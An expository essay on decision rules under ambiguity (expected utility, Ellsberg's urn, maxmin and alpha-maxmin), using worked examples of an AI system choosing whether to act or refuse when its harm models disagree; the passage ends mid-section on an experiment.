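# Should an AI system act on the most pessimistic of several harm estimates?

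## When models disagree about harm

When an AI system considers an action that might do harm, such as deleting a set of files or answering a medical question, it needs an estimate of how probable the harm is, and it may well have several. In this section, a *model* is a hypothesis about how the world works that gives each available action a probability of harm. Two models can fit the same data about equally well and still give different probabilities of harm for an action unlike anything in the data.

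When models disagree about how harmful an action would be, one policy is to take the action only if it still looks worthwhile under the most pessimistic plausible estimate. Another is to average the estimates, giving more weight to models with more support. The two policies can lead to opposite decisions from the same evidence. Economists and philosophers have debated versions of this problem since the 1920s, mostly using bets and urns as examples, and much of the vocabulary comes from that debate.

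### Expected utility

Averaging belongs to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability if the agent does A:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If the walker takes it, they stay dry but have to carry it, which is worth 5 in any weather. If they leave it, the walk is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Since 5 is higher than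 4, the walker should take the umbrella.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, their ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has a higher expected utility than taking it (4.4 against 4). Anyone who applies the theory to harm therefore has to say how bad the harm is on the same scale as the benefit.

### Three models of one action

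The walker had a single probability of rain, but real decisions often involve several conflicting estimates. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) describe John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who wants to know his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. They entered his details into five online calculators from American medical institutions. Three gave results between 25% and 27%, and the other two gave 50% and 53%. The estimates differed this much even though heart disease is a favourable case, in which statisticians can learn from a great many independent patients.

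A smaller example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. An action brings a benefit of 10. If harm occurs, it also brings a loss of 100. Refusing to act is worth 0. With a probability of harm p, the expected utility of acting is 10 − 100p, which is positive as long as p is below 10%. The system has three models of what the action will do:

| Model | Weight | Probability of harm | Expected utility of acting |
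|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.6 | 1% | 9 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5% | 5 |
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 30% | −20 |
| Weighted average | | 5.1% | 4.9 |

The weights are the probabilities the system gives to the models themselves. A Bayesian system starts with prior weights and revises them as data come in, so models that predicted the data well gain weight and the others lose it.

A system that averages the estimates gets 5.1%, well under the break-even point, so it acts. A *maxmin* system scores each action by its expected utility under the model that is worst for that action, then picks the action with the highest score. Acting scores −20 and refusing scores 0, so it refuses. Both systems use the same models and utilities, and both calculate correctly.

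The averaging system's decision depends heavily on how it sets the weights, while the maxmin system's depends heavily on which models it includes in the *plausible set*, the collection of models that a cautious rule takes into account. If the pessimistic model gained support while the other two kept their 2-to-1 proportion, its weight would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.28 before the averaging system refused. The maxmin system refuses at any weight, provided the pessimistic model stays in the plausible set.

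Refusing is worth 0 under every model in this example, which is a convenient assumption. Withholding medical advice can also do harm, and models' estimates of that harm may differ just as much.

### Risk and ambiguity

A second system might have just one, thoroughly tested model, which gives the same action a 5.1% probability of harm. Acting would again be worth 4.9. This system faces *risk*, which is uncertainty with known probabilities. The system with three models also faces *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. An *ambiguity neutral* agent averages over its models and adds no penalty for their disagreement, so it treats the two situations as equivalent. A maxmin agent acts when it has the single model but refuses when it has the three that disagree.

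Writers usually trace the distinction between measurable "risk" and unmeasurable "uncertainty" to the economist Frank Knight, who drew it in 1921. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, caution that Knight's distinction depended on whether objective probabilities were available, from theory or from observed frequencies. He thought that people without them would form estimates and act on those in the usual way. John Maynard Keynes was closer to the modern idea. He considered the prospect of a European war uncertain, unlike roulette, because there was no scientific basis for calculating its probability.

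Ambiguity may deserve separate treatment even though a weighted average can always turn it into a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes a bettor considering three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and knows they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is far better, but not which one. In every match, she gives each player a probability of one half of winning. Many people still think it reasonable for her to bet only on the first match. Her probabilities reflect which way her evidence leans, but not how much evidence she has.

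Gilboa and Marinacci point out that the classic arguments for expected utility imply that a rational agent should have some probability for every event, but don't determine which probability. They question why an agent should base a weighty decision on a number it picked more or less arbitrarily when the evidence leaves the choice open. The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are open to this objection. The average of 5.1% is a serious estimate if the weights come from a great deal of relevant data, but its value is much less clear if a designer made them up.

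### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument that ambiguity matters to choice is from 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the reader chooses first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV:

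| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer I to II, and IV to III. In each pair they take the bet whose chance of winning they know.

No single set of probabilities R, B and Y for red, black and yellow fits both choices. A person who maximises expected utility and prefers I to II must think red more probable than black, so R > B. If the same person prefers IV to III, then B + Y > R + Y, so B > R, which contradicts the first choice. The contradiction doesn't depend on the size of the prize or on any dislike of gambling as such, because every bet pays one of the same two amounts.

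The two choices also violate the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory in 1954. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with the payoff on yellow raised from nothing to $100, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

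Ellsberg put these choices to leading economists and statisticians and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Savage was among those who wanted to stand by choices that broke his own principle. These were conversations with colleagues rather than an experiment, but Machina and Siniscalchi report that later experiments found the same aversion to ambiguity among students, business owners, actuaries and executives. One study they describe varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50%, and the inconsistent choices were most common at 33%, close to Ellsberg's proportion.

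Aversion to ambiguity varies, however. It shrinks when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side, and it can reverse when the chance of winning is small, because an unknown chance might turn out to be a good one. Insurance buyers and sellers are both averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, but less so as the losses become more likely.

All this is evidence about how people choose. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, thought they ought not to choose this way. Somebody with the usual preferences favours I over II and IV over III, so they should presumably also prefer a coin flip between I and IV to a coin flip between II and III. But each flip pays $100 with probability one half whichever colour comes out of the urn, so the person strictly prefers one of two identical gambles to the other. Ellsberg later replied that the coin changes the problem. He has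 a point, since the coin removes the ambiguity, which gives a person who objects to ambiguity grounds for treating the flips and the original bets differently.

A second complaint, which Ellsberg attributed to an imagined, exasperated follower of Savage, is that caution counts the bad possibilities twice. In the three-model example, the pessimistic model has only a tenth of the weight but already contributes 3 of the 5.1 percentage points in the average, so the critic sees no reason to penalise the action again. The cautious chooser answers that the average is only as good as the judgments behind it. When those judgments are shaky and the stakes are high, it is sensible to favour actions whose value depends little on which probabilities are right, as long as they are not too much worse on the best estimate.

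Ellsberg proposed a weighted average of two numbers, the expected utility on the best estimate and the lowest expected utility that any reasonable set of probabilities allows. He thought that using the worst case alone would throw away real evidence. The weight on the best estimate is the chooser's confidence in it, from 0 to 1. In the three-model example the two numbers are 4.9 and −20, so acting scores higher than refusing only when confidence exceeds about 0.80. Ellsberg also saw that such a rule favours familiar actions over new ones, even when the familiar ones are known to be risky.

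### The worst outcome, the worst model and a large loss

"Assume the worst" can mean judging each option by its worst possible outcome or by the model that gives it the lowest chance of success. Every bet on the urn has the same worst outcome, $0, and the same best outcome, $100. As Ellsberg pointed out, a person who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent among all four bets, so that kind of pessimism cannot explain why most people prefer I to II and IV to III. Judging each bet by its worst model can explain these preferences, because the lowest chances of winning across all possible mixtures of black and yellow are 1/3 for bet I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV.

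With harm, too, the worst outcome differs from the worst model's estimate. In the three-model example, the worst outcome of acting is that harm occurs, which has a utility of 10 − 100 = −90. This figure ignores probability, so a system that compared worst outcomes would refuse even if every model put the chance of harm at one in a billion. It would also refuse nearly everything else. The most pessimistic model gives an expected utility of −20, which does account for the probability of harm.

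A large possible loss makes an agent careful even without pessimism about models, because expected utility already multiplies the loss by its probability. The table below changes one feature of the example at a time. Refusing is always worth 0, so a system that decides by a given column acts when the number in that column is positive.

| Case | Worst outcome | Worst model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
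| Original example | −90 | −20 | 4.9 |
| Pessimistic model at 9% instead of 30% | −90 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Loss of 200 instead of 100 | −190 | −50 | −0.2 |
| One agreed model at 5.1% | −90 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

In the second row, the models' estimates still differ by a factor of nine, but even the highest is below the break-even probability, so the maxmin system acts. In the third row, the ambiguity-neutral system refuses because doubling the loss has halved its break-even probability to 5%, just under its average estimate of 5.1%. Someone who saw only that refusal could easily mistake it for pessimism about models. The size of the loss alone could produce some of the caution people want from an AI system, which would reduce how much pessimism they need to add.

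### Three senses of "principled"

Defenders of a decision rule often call it principled, which may mean any of three things. The rule may follow from axioms of choice that seem acceptable on their own. Savage's theorem, for example, shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, and a weaker set of axioms leads to maxmin. The rule may instead carry a guarantee about outcomes, such as a proof that a system following it will rarely do harm, given stated assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related, older argument that maximising expected utility gives good results in the long run. Finally, systems that use the rule may do better in tests than systems that do not. A rule can be principled in one of these senses and fail in another. Good axioms do not protect a system from a danger that all its models leave out, and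 good test results may not carry over to situations unlike the tests.

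## Choosing by the worst model: the maxmin rule

In the three-model example, the maxmin system refuses because it judges acting by the 30% model alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave this rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Roughly as Savage had done for expected utility, they set out conditions on an agent's preferences and proved that any agent who meets them chooses as if by the worst of several probability estimates. They started from Ellsberg's finding and suggested that someone betting on an urn of unknown composition has too little information to settle on one probability. The person therefore considers several and, being averse to uncertainty, values each bet at the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it.

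### The rule

In this theory an *act* is anything the agent can choose, together with its result in each possible state of the world. The three-model example has two states, one in which acting would cause harm and one in which it would not. Acting yields −90 if there is harm and 10 if there is none, while refusing yields 0 either way. A *prior* assigns probabilities to the states, so each model supplies one prior. The agent has a utility function u and a set C of priors, and the value of an act f is

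V(f) = the minimum, over all priors P in C, of E_P[u(f)]

where E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under P. The agent picks the act with the highest V. As before, acting scores −20 and refusing scores 0.

The set C is *closed*, meaning that it includes its own boundary, so a lowest value exists. It is also *convex*, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members, so a set containing the 1% and 30% models also contains every figure in between. Including these figures doesn't change the choice, because expected utility is linear in the probability of harm and its lowest value is therefore always at one end of the range.

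The result of an act can be a lottery with known odds. This device, from a 1963 paper by Anscombe and Aumann, lets an agent mix acts. An even mix of f and g gives, in each state, a fair coin toss between their results in that state. A *constant act* has the same result in every state. That result may be a lottery, so a constant act can be risky, but it is never ambiguous.

### The axioms

Expected utility theory shares four of the six axioms. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive. If one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, the agent ranks the first act at least as high (monotonicity). If act f is better than act g and g is better than act h, some mix of f and h is better than g and some other mix is worse (continuity). Finally, the agent prefers at least one act to another.

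The other two axioms replace *independence*, the counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle in this setting. Under independence, an agent who prefers f to g must also prefer a mix of f with any third act h to the same mix of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Suppose a system can install patch A or patch B on a faulty server. Under one model A is worth 10 and B is worth −4, and under the other the values are reversed. The system has no reason to favour either patch, so it is indifferent. Mixing B half and half with itself gives B, which is still worth 10 or −4 depending on the model. Mixing A half and half with B gives something worth 3 under both models. Independence requires the system to be indifferent between these mixes as well, but a system that dislikes not knowing which model is right has a good reason to prefer the mix of A and B.

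*Certainty independence* applies the requirement only when h is a constant act. A constant act is worth the same under every model, so mixing with it provides no hedge. If the worst-case value of f is v and the constant act is worth k, an even mix is worth (v + k)/2 in the worst case, and the same model is still the worst. Gilboa and Marinacci compare mixing with a constant act to changing the unit of measurement.

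*Uncertainty aversion* requires an agent that is indifferent between two acts to like any mix of them at least as much as either one alone. In the server example, each patch has a maxmin value of −4 and the even mix has a value of 3. A maxmin system that could also do nothing, for a value of 0, would reject either patch alone but accept a coin toss between them. It accepts the toss only if it treats the toss and the resulting patch as a single gamble. Once the coin has landed, it has one patch with a worst case of −4 and would rather do nothing. This is one of several ways a maxmin system's preferences can reverse over time.

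People do not always satisfy certainty independence, though it looks mild. The axiom requires their ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with a constant act in any proportion. Gilboa and Marinacci raise the worry that when the constant act makes up nearly all of both mixes, hardly any ambiguity is left, so a person might reasonably rank two almost certain prospects differently from two very uncertain ones. A weaker version of the axiom avoids this worry by holding the constant act's share of the mix fixed. The experiment in *A test of (weak) certainty independence* (2023) found behaviour that conflicts with both versions, because people's attitude to ambiguity depended on their chances of winning. The maxmin rule depends just as much on the axiom of uncertainty aversion. *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility* (2025) weakens that axiom, and the agent then has several sets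 of priors and a formula that combines worst cases with best cases.

### What the theorem proves

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the formula for V represents them for some utility function u and some closed, convex set C. C is unique, and u is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

The proof turns axioms about preferences into properties of V. It treats each act as a list of utilities, one for each state. Certainty independence implies that doubling every entry doubles V, and that adding 5 to every entry adds 5 to V. Uncertainty aversion implies that the V of two lists added together is at least the sum of their separate Vs. A standard theorem about separating convex sets then shows that V is the minimum of a family of weighted sums of the entries. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, and V's behaviour on constant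 lists means that the weights in each sum add up to 1. Each set of weights is therefore a probability distribution, and C is the set of these distributions.

If the agent also satisfies full independence, C contains only one prior and maxmin becomes ordinary expected utility. Schmeidler had already weakened independence in a different way, which led to degrees of belief that need not add up like probabilities. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes maxmin as keeping beliefs additive but allowing more than one prior.

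Maxmin is principled in the sense that it follows from axioms. But the axioms don't guarantee that an agent who obeys them will do little harm, and they don't determine which set of models the agent should have.

### Where the set comes from

By the theorem, an observer who had seen enough of an agent's preferences could work out C. The designer of an AI system must instead supply C before the system has chosen anything. The following four systems all satisfy every axiom, but they don't all make the same choice in the three-model example. A system with all three models refuses. If the designer leaves out the 30% model, the worst value of acting is 5 and the system acts. A system with only the 1% model also acts. If C contains every probability from 0 to 100%, the worst value of acting is −90 and the system refuses, as it would refuse anything that could conceivably go wrong.

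Gilboa and Marinacci point out that a set of probabilities inferred from choices combines information with taste. Somebody who bets on a coin as if the chance of heads were exactly one half may have tested the coin thoroughly, or may know nothing about it and not mind. Similarly, an agent whose evidence allows a wide range of probabilities may act on a narrower range because ambiguity bothers it less. Nehring (2016) argues more generally that no formal inference can lead from purely behavioural data to anything beyond behaviour, and discusses Gilboa and Schmeidler's model as an example.

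This matters for the common complaint that maxmin is paranoid because it assumes nature picks the probabilities to harm the agent. An agent who fits the axioms need not assume this, because its set may already leave out the most pessimistic possibilities. The complaint is much stronger if C contains every model that the evidence allows. The statistician Abraham Wald had something like this case in mind in 1950, when he called the worst-case rule reasonable for an experimenter who has no prior distribution or does not know it. A designer who lists the plausible models and applies maxmin to the whole list is in a similar position to Wald's experimenter. The axioms are a weak defence of that designer's choice, and a better argument would start from the models and explain why the worst one should determine the choice.

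### Caution and the burden of proof

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) offer such an argument in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They call a choice *objectively rational* if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. They compare being able to convince someone to having a proof. They concede that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", because the standard is what other people accept rather than what is true.

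Each standard has its own ranking. The objective ranking places f at or above g only if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. The economist Truman Bewley had proposed this unanimity rule earlier, and *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) interprets it as a panel of experts who must all agree. The rule often leaves two acts unranked. In the three-model example, acting is better than refusing under the 1% and 5% models but worse under the 30% model, so the objective ranking does not order them. The system still has to choose, so the subjective ranking must cover every pair of acts.

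Two axioms connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires that if one act is objectively at least as good as another, it is also subjectively at least as good. *Caution* requires the agent to like a constant act at least as much as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain act is objectively at least as good.

The derivation of maxmin starts by comparing acting, whose worst-case value is −20, with sure outcomes. A sure loss of 21 is worse than acting under all three models, so by consistency the system acts. A sure loss of 19 is better than acting under the 30% model, so the models do not unanimously favour acting, and by caution the system takes the loss. The same reasoning applies to every sure outcome below or above −20, so the system must value acting exactly as much as a sure loss of 20. Repeating this for each act shows that the system values each one at its worst case, and by transitivity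 it ranks the acts by those values.

Given these two axioms, Gilboa and colleagues don't need to assume uncertainty aversion, because caution implies it. A slightly stronger form of caution, which breaks ties in favour of certainty, also lets them drop certainty independence for the subjective ranking. The same set of priors represents both rankings, so the argument can use the designer's list of plausible models directly.

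When plausible models disagree about whether acting beats a sure alternative, the maxmin rule has the system take the sure alternative, which is appealing when people could be harmed. If the system acted and somebody got hurt, its operator could defend the decision only by appealing to the favourable models, and a plausible model would support the injured person's complaint. But the defence from subjective rationality applies to both choices. Nobody can prove that either refusing or acting was wrong, since the 30% model supports refusing and the other two support acting, so caution is the only reason to prefer refusing.

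Gilboa and colleagues regard consistency as essential to their interpretation and caution as "a much more demanding assumption". An averaging system also satisfies consistency, because an act that is better under every prior is better under any average of them. If the subjective ranking satisfies full independence instead of caution, the agent maximises expected utility under one prior from the set. With neither caution nor full independence, the agent may apply maxmin to only part of the set.

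Other changes to the caution axiom produce different rules. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, relax caution but keep the other axioms, and obtain alpha-maxmin, a weighted average of an act's worst-case and best-case values. In a related setting, *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) replaces caution with an opposite axiom called "Abandon", which produces "Reckless" preferences that rank acts by their best case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast maxmin with two other rules that reject any option worse than some other option under every prior. One of them, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one prior, so in the three-model example it permits both acting and refusing.

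Both sides therefore accept that a unanimous ranking should be followed, and they disagree about what to do when the estimates rank the options differently. The 2010 theorem shows what a defender of maxmin has to accept, but it gives no independent reason for caution. That reason would have to come from facts about the decision, such as that the harm is irreversible and the benefit can be postponed.

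### Is refusing a sure outcome?

Caution favours constant acts, and a constant act can be dangerous. Suppose a system cannot refuse and must choose between a new procedure and an old one. The values of success and harm are the same as before, as are the three models' estimates for the new procedure. Long experience shows that the old one does harm 29% of the time, so it is worth 10 − 29 = −19 under every model, which beats the new procedure's worst case of −20. Under maxmin, the system picks the old procedure. This avoids unknown odds, but the old procedure does harm far more often than the 5.1% that the models estimate on average for the new one. Ellsberg noticed that this sort of rule favours familiar options, and caution makes that preference part of the rule.

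A more serious problem is that refusing may not be a constant act at all. Its value of 0 under every model was a convenient assumption, and even events that have nothing to do with the choice can spoil it. Suppose that, under the 1% model, a separate loss of 50 will occur whatever the system does:

| Model | Acting | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −41 | −50 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | −20 | 0 |
| Worst case | −41 | −50 |

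The maxmin system now acts. The extra loss is the same for both options, so it is no reason to change the choice, but it makes the optimistic model the worst one for both. The 30% model's estimate therefore no longer affects the decision. An averaging system still makes the same choice, because both options lose 30 points on average and acting keeps its lead of 4.9.

Caution does not directly apply to this comparison, because neither option is constant. Maxmin still ranks them, by finding the sure loss equivalent to each and comparing 41 with 50. Savage suggested a different worst-case rule, *minimax regret*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish from their own. It measures how far each option falls short of the best option under the same model, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The separate loss cancels out of these shortfalls. Acting falls short by 20 under the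 30% model, and refusing falls short by at most 9, so refusing is still the choice under this rule. However, the maxmin theorem does not support the regret rule.

Disagreement among the models therefore justifies refusing only if refusing has the same value under every model. Otherwise refusing is just the default, and the maxmin rule does not favour defaults. Gilboa and Marinacci mention a rule that does, under which an agent keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every model. They find it a plausible description of how organisations behave, but add that many people consider it less than rational.

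### What the rule ignores

Suppose the pessimistic model stays in the set but its weight drops from 0.1 to 0.001, while the weights of the other two models stay in a 2-to-1 ratio. The table compares this case with a few others.

| Weight of the 30% model | Average probability of harm | Average value of acting | Maxmin value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | −6.2 | −20 |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 4.9 | −20 |
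| 0.001 | 2.4% | 7.6 | −20 |
| Not in the set | 2.3% | 7.7 | 5 |

Removing the model once its weight has fallen to 0.001 changes the average value by less than 0.1 and the maxmin value by 25. With the model included, the maxmin value of acting doesn't depend on the other two models, and would still be −20 if both gave a zero probability of harm.

The agent in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory has a set of priors but no weights on them, so there are none for the maxmin rule to ignore. The theory fits a case in which a designer has three models and no basis for calling one more probable than another.

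Sometimes, however, the weights come from evidence. Suppose the system observes fourteen similar, independent actions, and none of them does harm. Under the 30% model the chance of such a run is about 0.7%, and Bayes' rule cuts the model's weight from 0.1 to about 0.001. A maxmin system that keeps the same set of models refuses the fifteenth action for the same reason it would have refused the first. The designer could instead remove any model whose weight falls below a threshold, but then the decision depends on the threshold chosen. The system acts if the threshold is 0.002 and refuses if it is 0.0005.

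## Mixing the worst and the best model: alpha-maxmin

Under maxmin, an action's score depends only on the model in which it does worst. A milder rule also counts the model in which it does best. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule of this kind in 1951 for people who know nothing about the probabilities. Later writers applied it to sets of probabilities, and it is now usually called *alpha-maxmin*.

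### The rule

An action f has the value

V(f) = *a* × (lowest expected utility of f under any model) + (1 − *a*) × (highest expected utility of f under any model)

where *a* is a number from 0 to 1. Setting *a* to 1 gives maxmin, and setting it to 0 gives *maxmax*, which judges every action by its best model.

In the three-model example, acting is worth −20 under the worst model and 9 under the best, so its value is −20*a* + 9(1 − *a*) = 9 − 29*a*. Refusing is still worth 0. The system therefore acts only if *a* is below 9/29, or about 0.31. If the two extremes get equal weight, acting is worth −5.5 and the system refuses.

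The system acts as if the probability of harm were a weighted average of 1% and 30%, with weight *a* on the 30%. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Xia, 2020) describes this as a game between two selves. An optimistic self picks the probability that makes the action look best, a pessimistic self picks the one that makes it look worst, and the agent uses a mixture of the two.

Ellsberg's proposal looks similar, but it mixes the worst case with the best *estimate* instead of the best case. It therefore needs the model weights, which alpha-maxmin does not use.

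### Only the extremes count

The 5% model has no effect on the formula 9 − 29*a* either. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Weighted average value of acting | Alpha-maxmin value | Acts if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 9 − 29*a* | 0.31 |
| Middle model at 25% instead of 5% | −1.1 | 9 − 29*a* | 0.31 |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | −14.6 | 9 − 29*a* | 0.31 |
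| Optimistic model at 0% instead of 1% | 5.5 | 10 − 30*a* | 0.33 |
| Pessimistic model at 60% instead of 30% | 1.9 | 9 − 59*a* | 0.15 |

An averaging system would refuse if the middle model's estimate were raised to 25%, or if most of the weight were shifted to the pessimistic model. An alpha-maxmin system doesn't respond to either change. Like maxmin, it also ignores a long run of harmless actions. The smooth ambiguity model, the main alternative to alpha-maxmin, uses the weights.

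The last two rows show that the pessimistic end of the set matters more than the optimistic end. No model can make acting worth more than the benefit of 10, but a sufficiently pessimistic one can lower its value to −90. Adding a pessimistic model to the set can therefore reverse the decision, which an additional optimistic model would barely change. Alpha-maxmin reduces maxmin's dependence on the most pessimistic model but does not remove it.

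Ignoring the weights is easier to defend when nobody has weights to use. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a planner protecting three buildings from an earthquake. The planner can make two of them safe and leave the third to collapse, or give each one a 2/3 chance of surviving. Both plans lead to one collapse on average. Under the equal plan, the number of collapses depends on how the failures are linked, which the planner doesn't know. Exactly one building might always fall, or all three might fall together with probability 1/3 and otherwise all survive.

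If the damage grows with the square of the number of collapses, the unequal plan causes damage of 1 and the equal plan causes expected damage between 1 and 3. The unequal plan is then better for any *a* above 0. Blanchet and colleagues find more generally that a planner who prefers equal protection must like either ambiguity or risk.

### Separating ambiguity from attitude

Alpha-maxmin is appealing partly because it seems to separate how much ambiguity there is, which the set of models represents, from how much the agent dislikes it, which *a* represents. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't separate the two, because it derives the set only after assuming that the agent dislikes ambiguity.

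In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci dropped that assumption and kept the other maxmin axioms. They say an agent *unambiguously* prefers f to g if the preference survives mixing both acts with any third act in any proportion, so that hedging doesn't affect the comparison. They prove that a unique set of priors, C, represents this partial ranking, in that the agent unambiguously prefers f to g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in C. They interpret C as the ambiguity the agent perceives.

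The value the agent gives to an act always lies between the act's lowest and highest expected utilities over C, so some weight *a* reproduces that value, but the weight may differ between acts. To get a single *a* for all acts, Ghirardato and colleagues add an axiom under which the agent is indifferent between any two acts with the same lowest and highest expected utilities over C.

This axiom is demanding. In the three-model example, acting is worth 9, 5 and −20. Suppose another action is worth 9, −19 and −20, with the middle model giving it a 29% chance of harm. The axiom requires the system to be indifferent between the two actions, even if nearly all the evidence supports the middle model.

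Eichberger, Grant and colleagues showed in *The α-MEU model* (2011) that with finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin agent satisfies these axioms only if *a* is 0 or 1. The axioms can allow values in between when there are infinitely many states, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. The three-model example has only two states, harm and no harm, so the 2004 axioms don't support a system with *a* = 0.3.

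The reason is clear if the system with *a* = 0.3 also considers a precaution, such as a backup, that helps only if harm occurs. The original action does worst under the 30% model, so the system judges it as if the probability of harm were 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 1% = 9.7%. The precaution does worst under the 1% model, so the system judges it as if the probability were 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 30% = 21.3%.

A second system that uses maxmax, and whose models range only from 9.7% to 21.3%, would make exactly the same choices. This narrower range is the set C that the choices reveal, and relative to it *a* is 0. Similarly, a system with *a* above one half makes the same choices as a pure maxmin system with a narrower range. With *a* = 0.75, that range is 8.25% to 22.75%.

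### One pattern of choices, many weights

An observer who saw all of a system's choices could not tell whether it was moderately hopeful about a wide range of models or extremely hopeful about a narrow one. Frick and colleagues show that, leaving aside *a* = 1/2 and sets with only one prior, choices reveal whether *a* is above or below one half. But many values on that side fit the same choices, each with its own set of priors, and values closer to one half go with larger sets.

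So the set C doesn't cleanly measure perceived ambiguity. *Symmetry Axioms and Perceived Ambiguity* (Mukerji, Klibanoff and Seo, 2017) identifies the condition under which it does in a symmetric setting, and calls that condition "rather stringent". When the condition fails, C also reflects the agent's tastes. In the example above, the revealed range is 40% as wide as the range of the actual models, purely because *a* is 0.3.

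Frick and colleagues show that two descriptions of an agent that lead to the same decisions can lead to different ones once the agent learns something. Their example has three possible states, and under every prior the second and third are equally probable. In one description, *a* is 3/4 and the probability of the first state ranges from 1/6 to 5/6. In the other, *a* is 1 and the range is 1/3 to 2/3. Under both, a bet on the first state is worth a third of the prize, and every other choice is also the same.

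The agent then learns that the third state does not hold and updates every prior by Bayes' rule. The first range becomes 2/7 to 10/11 and the second becomes 1/2 to 4/5. The bet is now worth about 0.44 of the prize under the first description and 0.50 under the second. Two designers could therefore build systems that make the same decisions today but different ones after seeing the same evidence.

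### Giving *a* a meaning of its own

The value of *a* can be determined, but only with something beyond ordinary choices between acts. Frick and colleagues add the "objective" ranking from the previous section, which places one act above another only if it is better under every prior. This ranking determines the set of priors. Their main axiom then requires the agent to choose f over g whenever f is at least as good in both the worst case and the best case. With these additions, *a* is unique unless the set has only one prior, and a higher *a* means more concern for security, even between agents with different sets.

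*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) starts from a ranking that prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well in both its worst and its best case. This leaves acting and refusing unranked in the three-model example, because acting has the better best case and refusing has the better worst case. The weight *a* settles such comparisons, and it is again unique.

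Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry*, identify the set of probabilities from the agent's behaviour. They consider situations that repeat indefinitely and have a symmetric structure, so that it makes sense to bet on long-run frequencies. These bets reveal which probabilities matter to the agent. A system that repeatedly performs the same kind of action would bet on whether the long-run rate of harm is 1%, 5% or 30%. This is a natural source for the set when a system does routine work, but much less so for an unprecedented action, which has no obvious series of repetitions.

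In all three approaches, *a* has a meaning once the set of models has been fixed in some other way. The designer of an AI system can fix the set by listing the models, so the identification problem is less serious for a designer than for an economist who observes only choices. But a value of *a* that suits one list may not suit another. With *a* = 0.3, the system in the example acts, but it would refuse if somebody added a model with a 60% probability of harm.

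### How people choose

One way to set *a* might be to measure it in people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times. Only one account would pay out. One had a known 1/3 chance of being the account that paid, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Subjects bought tokens in the accounts at prices that changed from round to round. Those who disliked ambiguity could buy equal amounts in the two unknown accounts, so that the proportion no longer mattered, but this meant giving up the chance to buy more tokens in the cheaper one.

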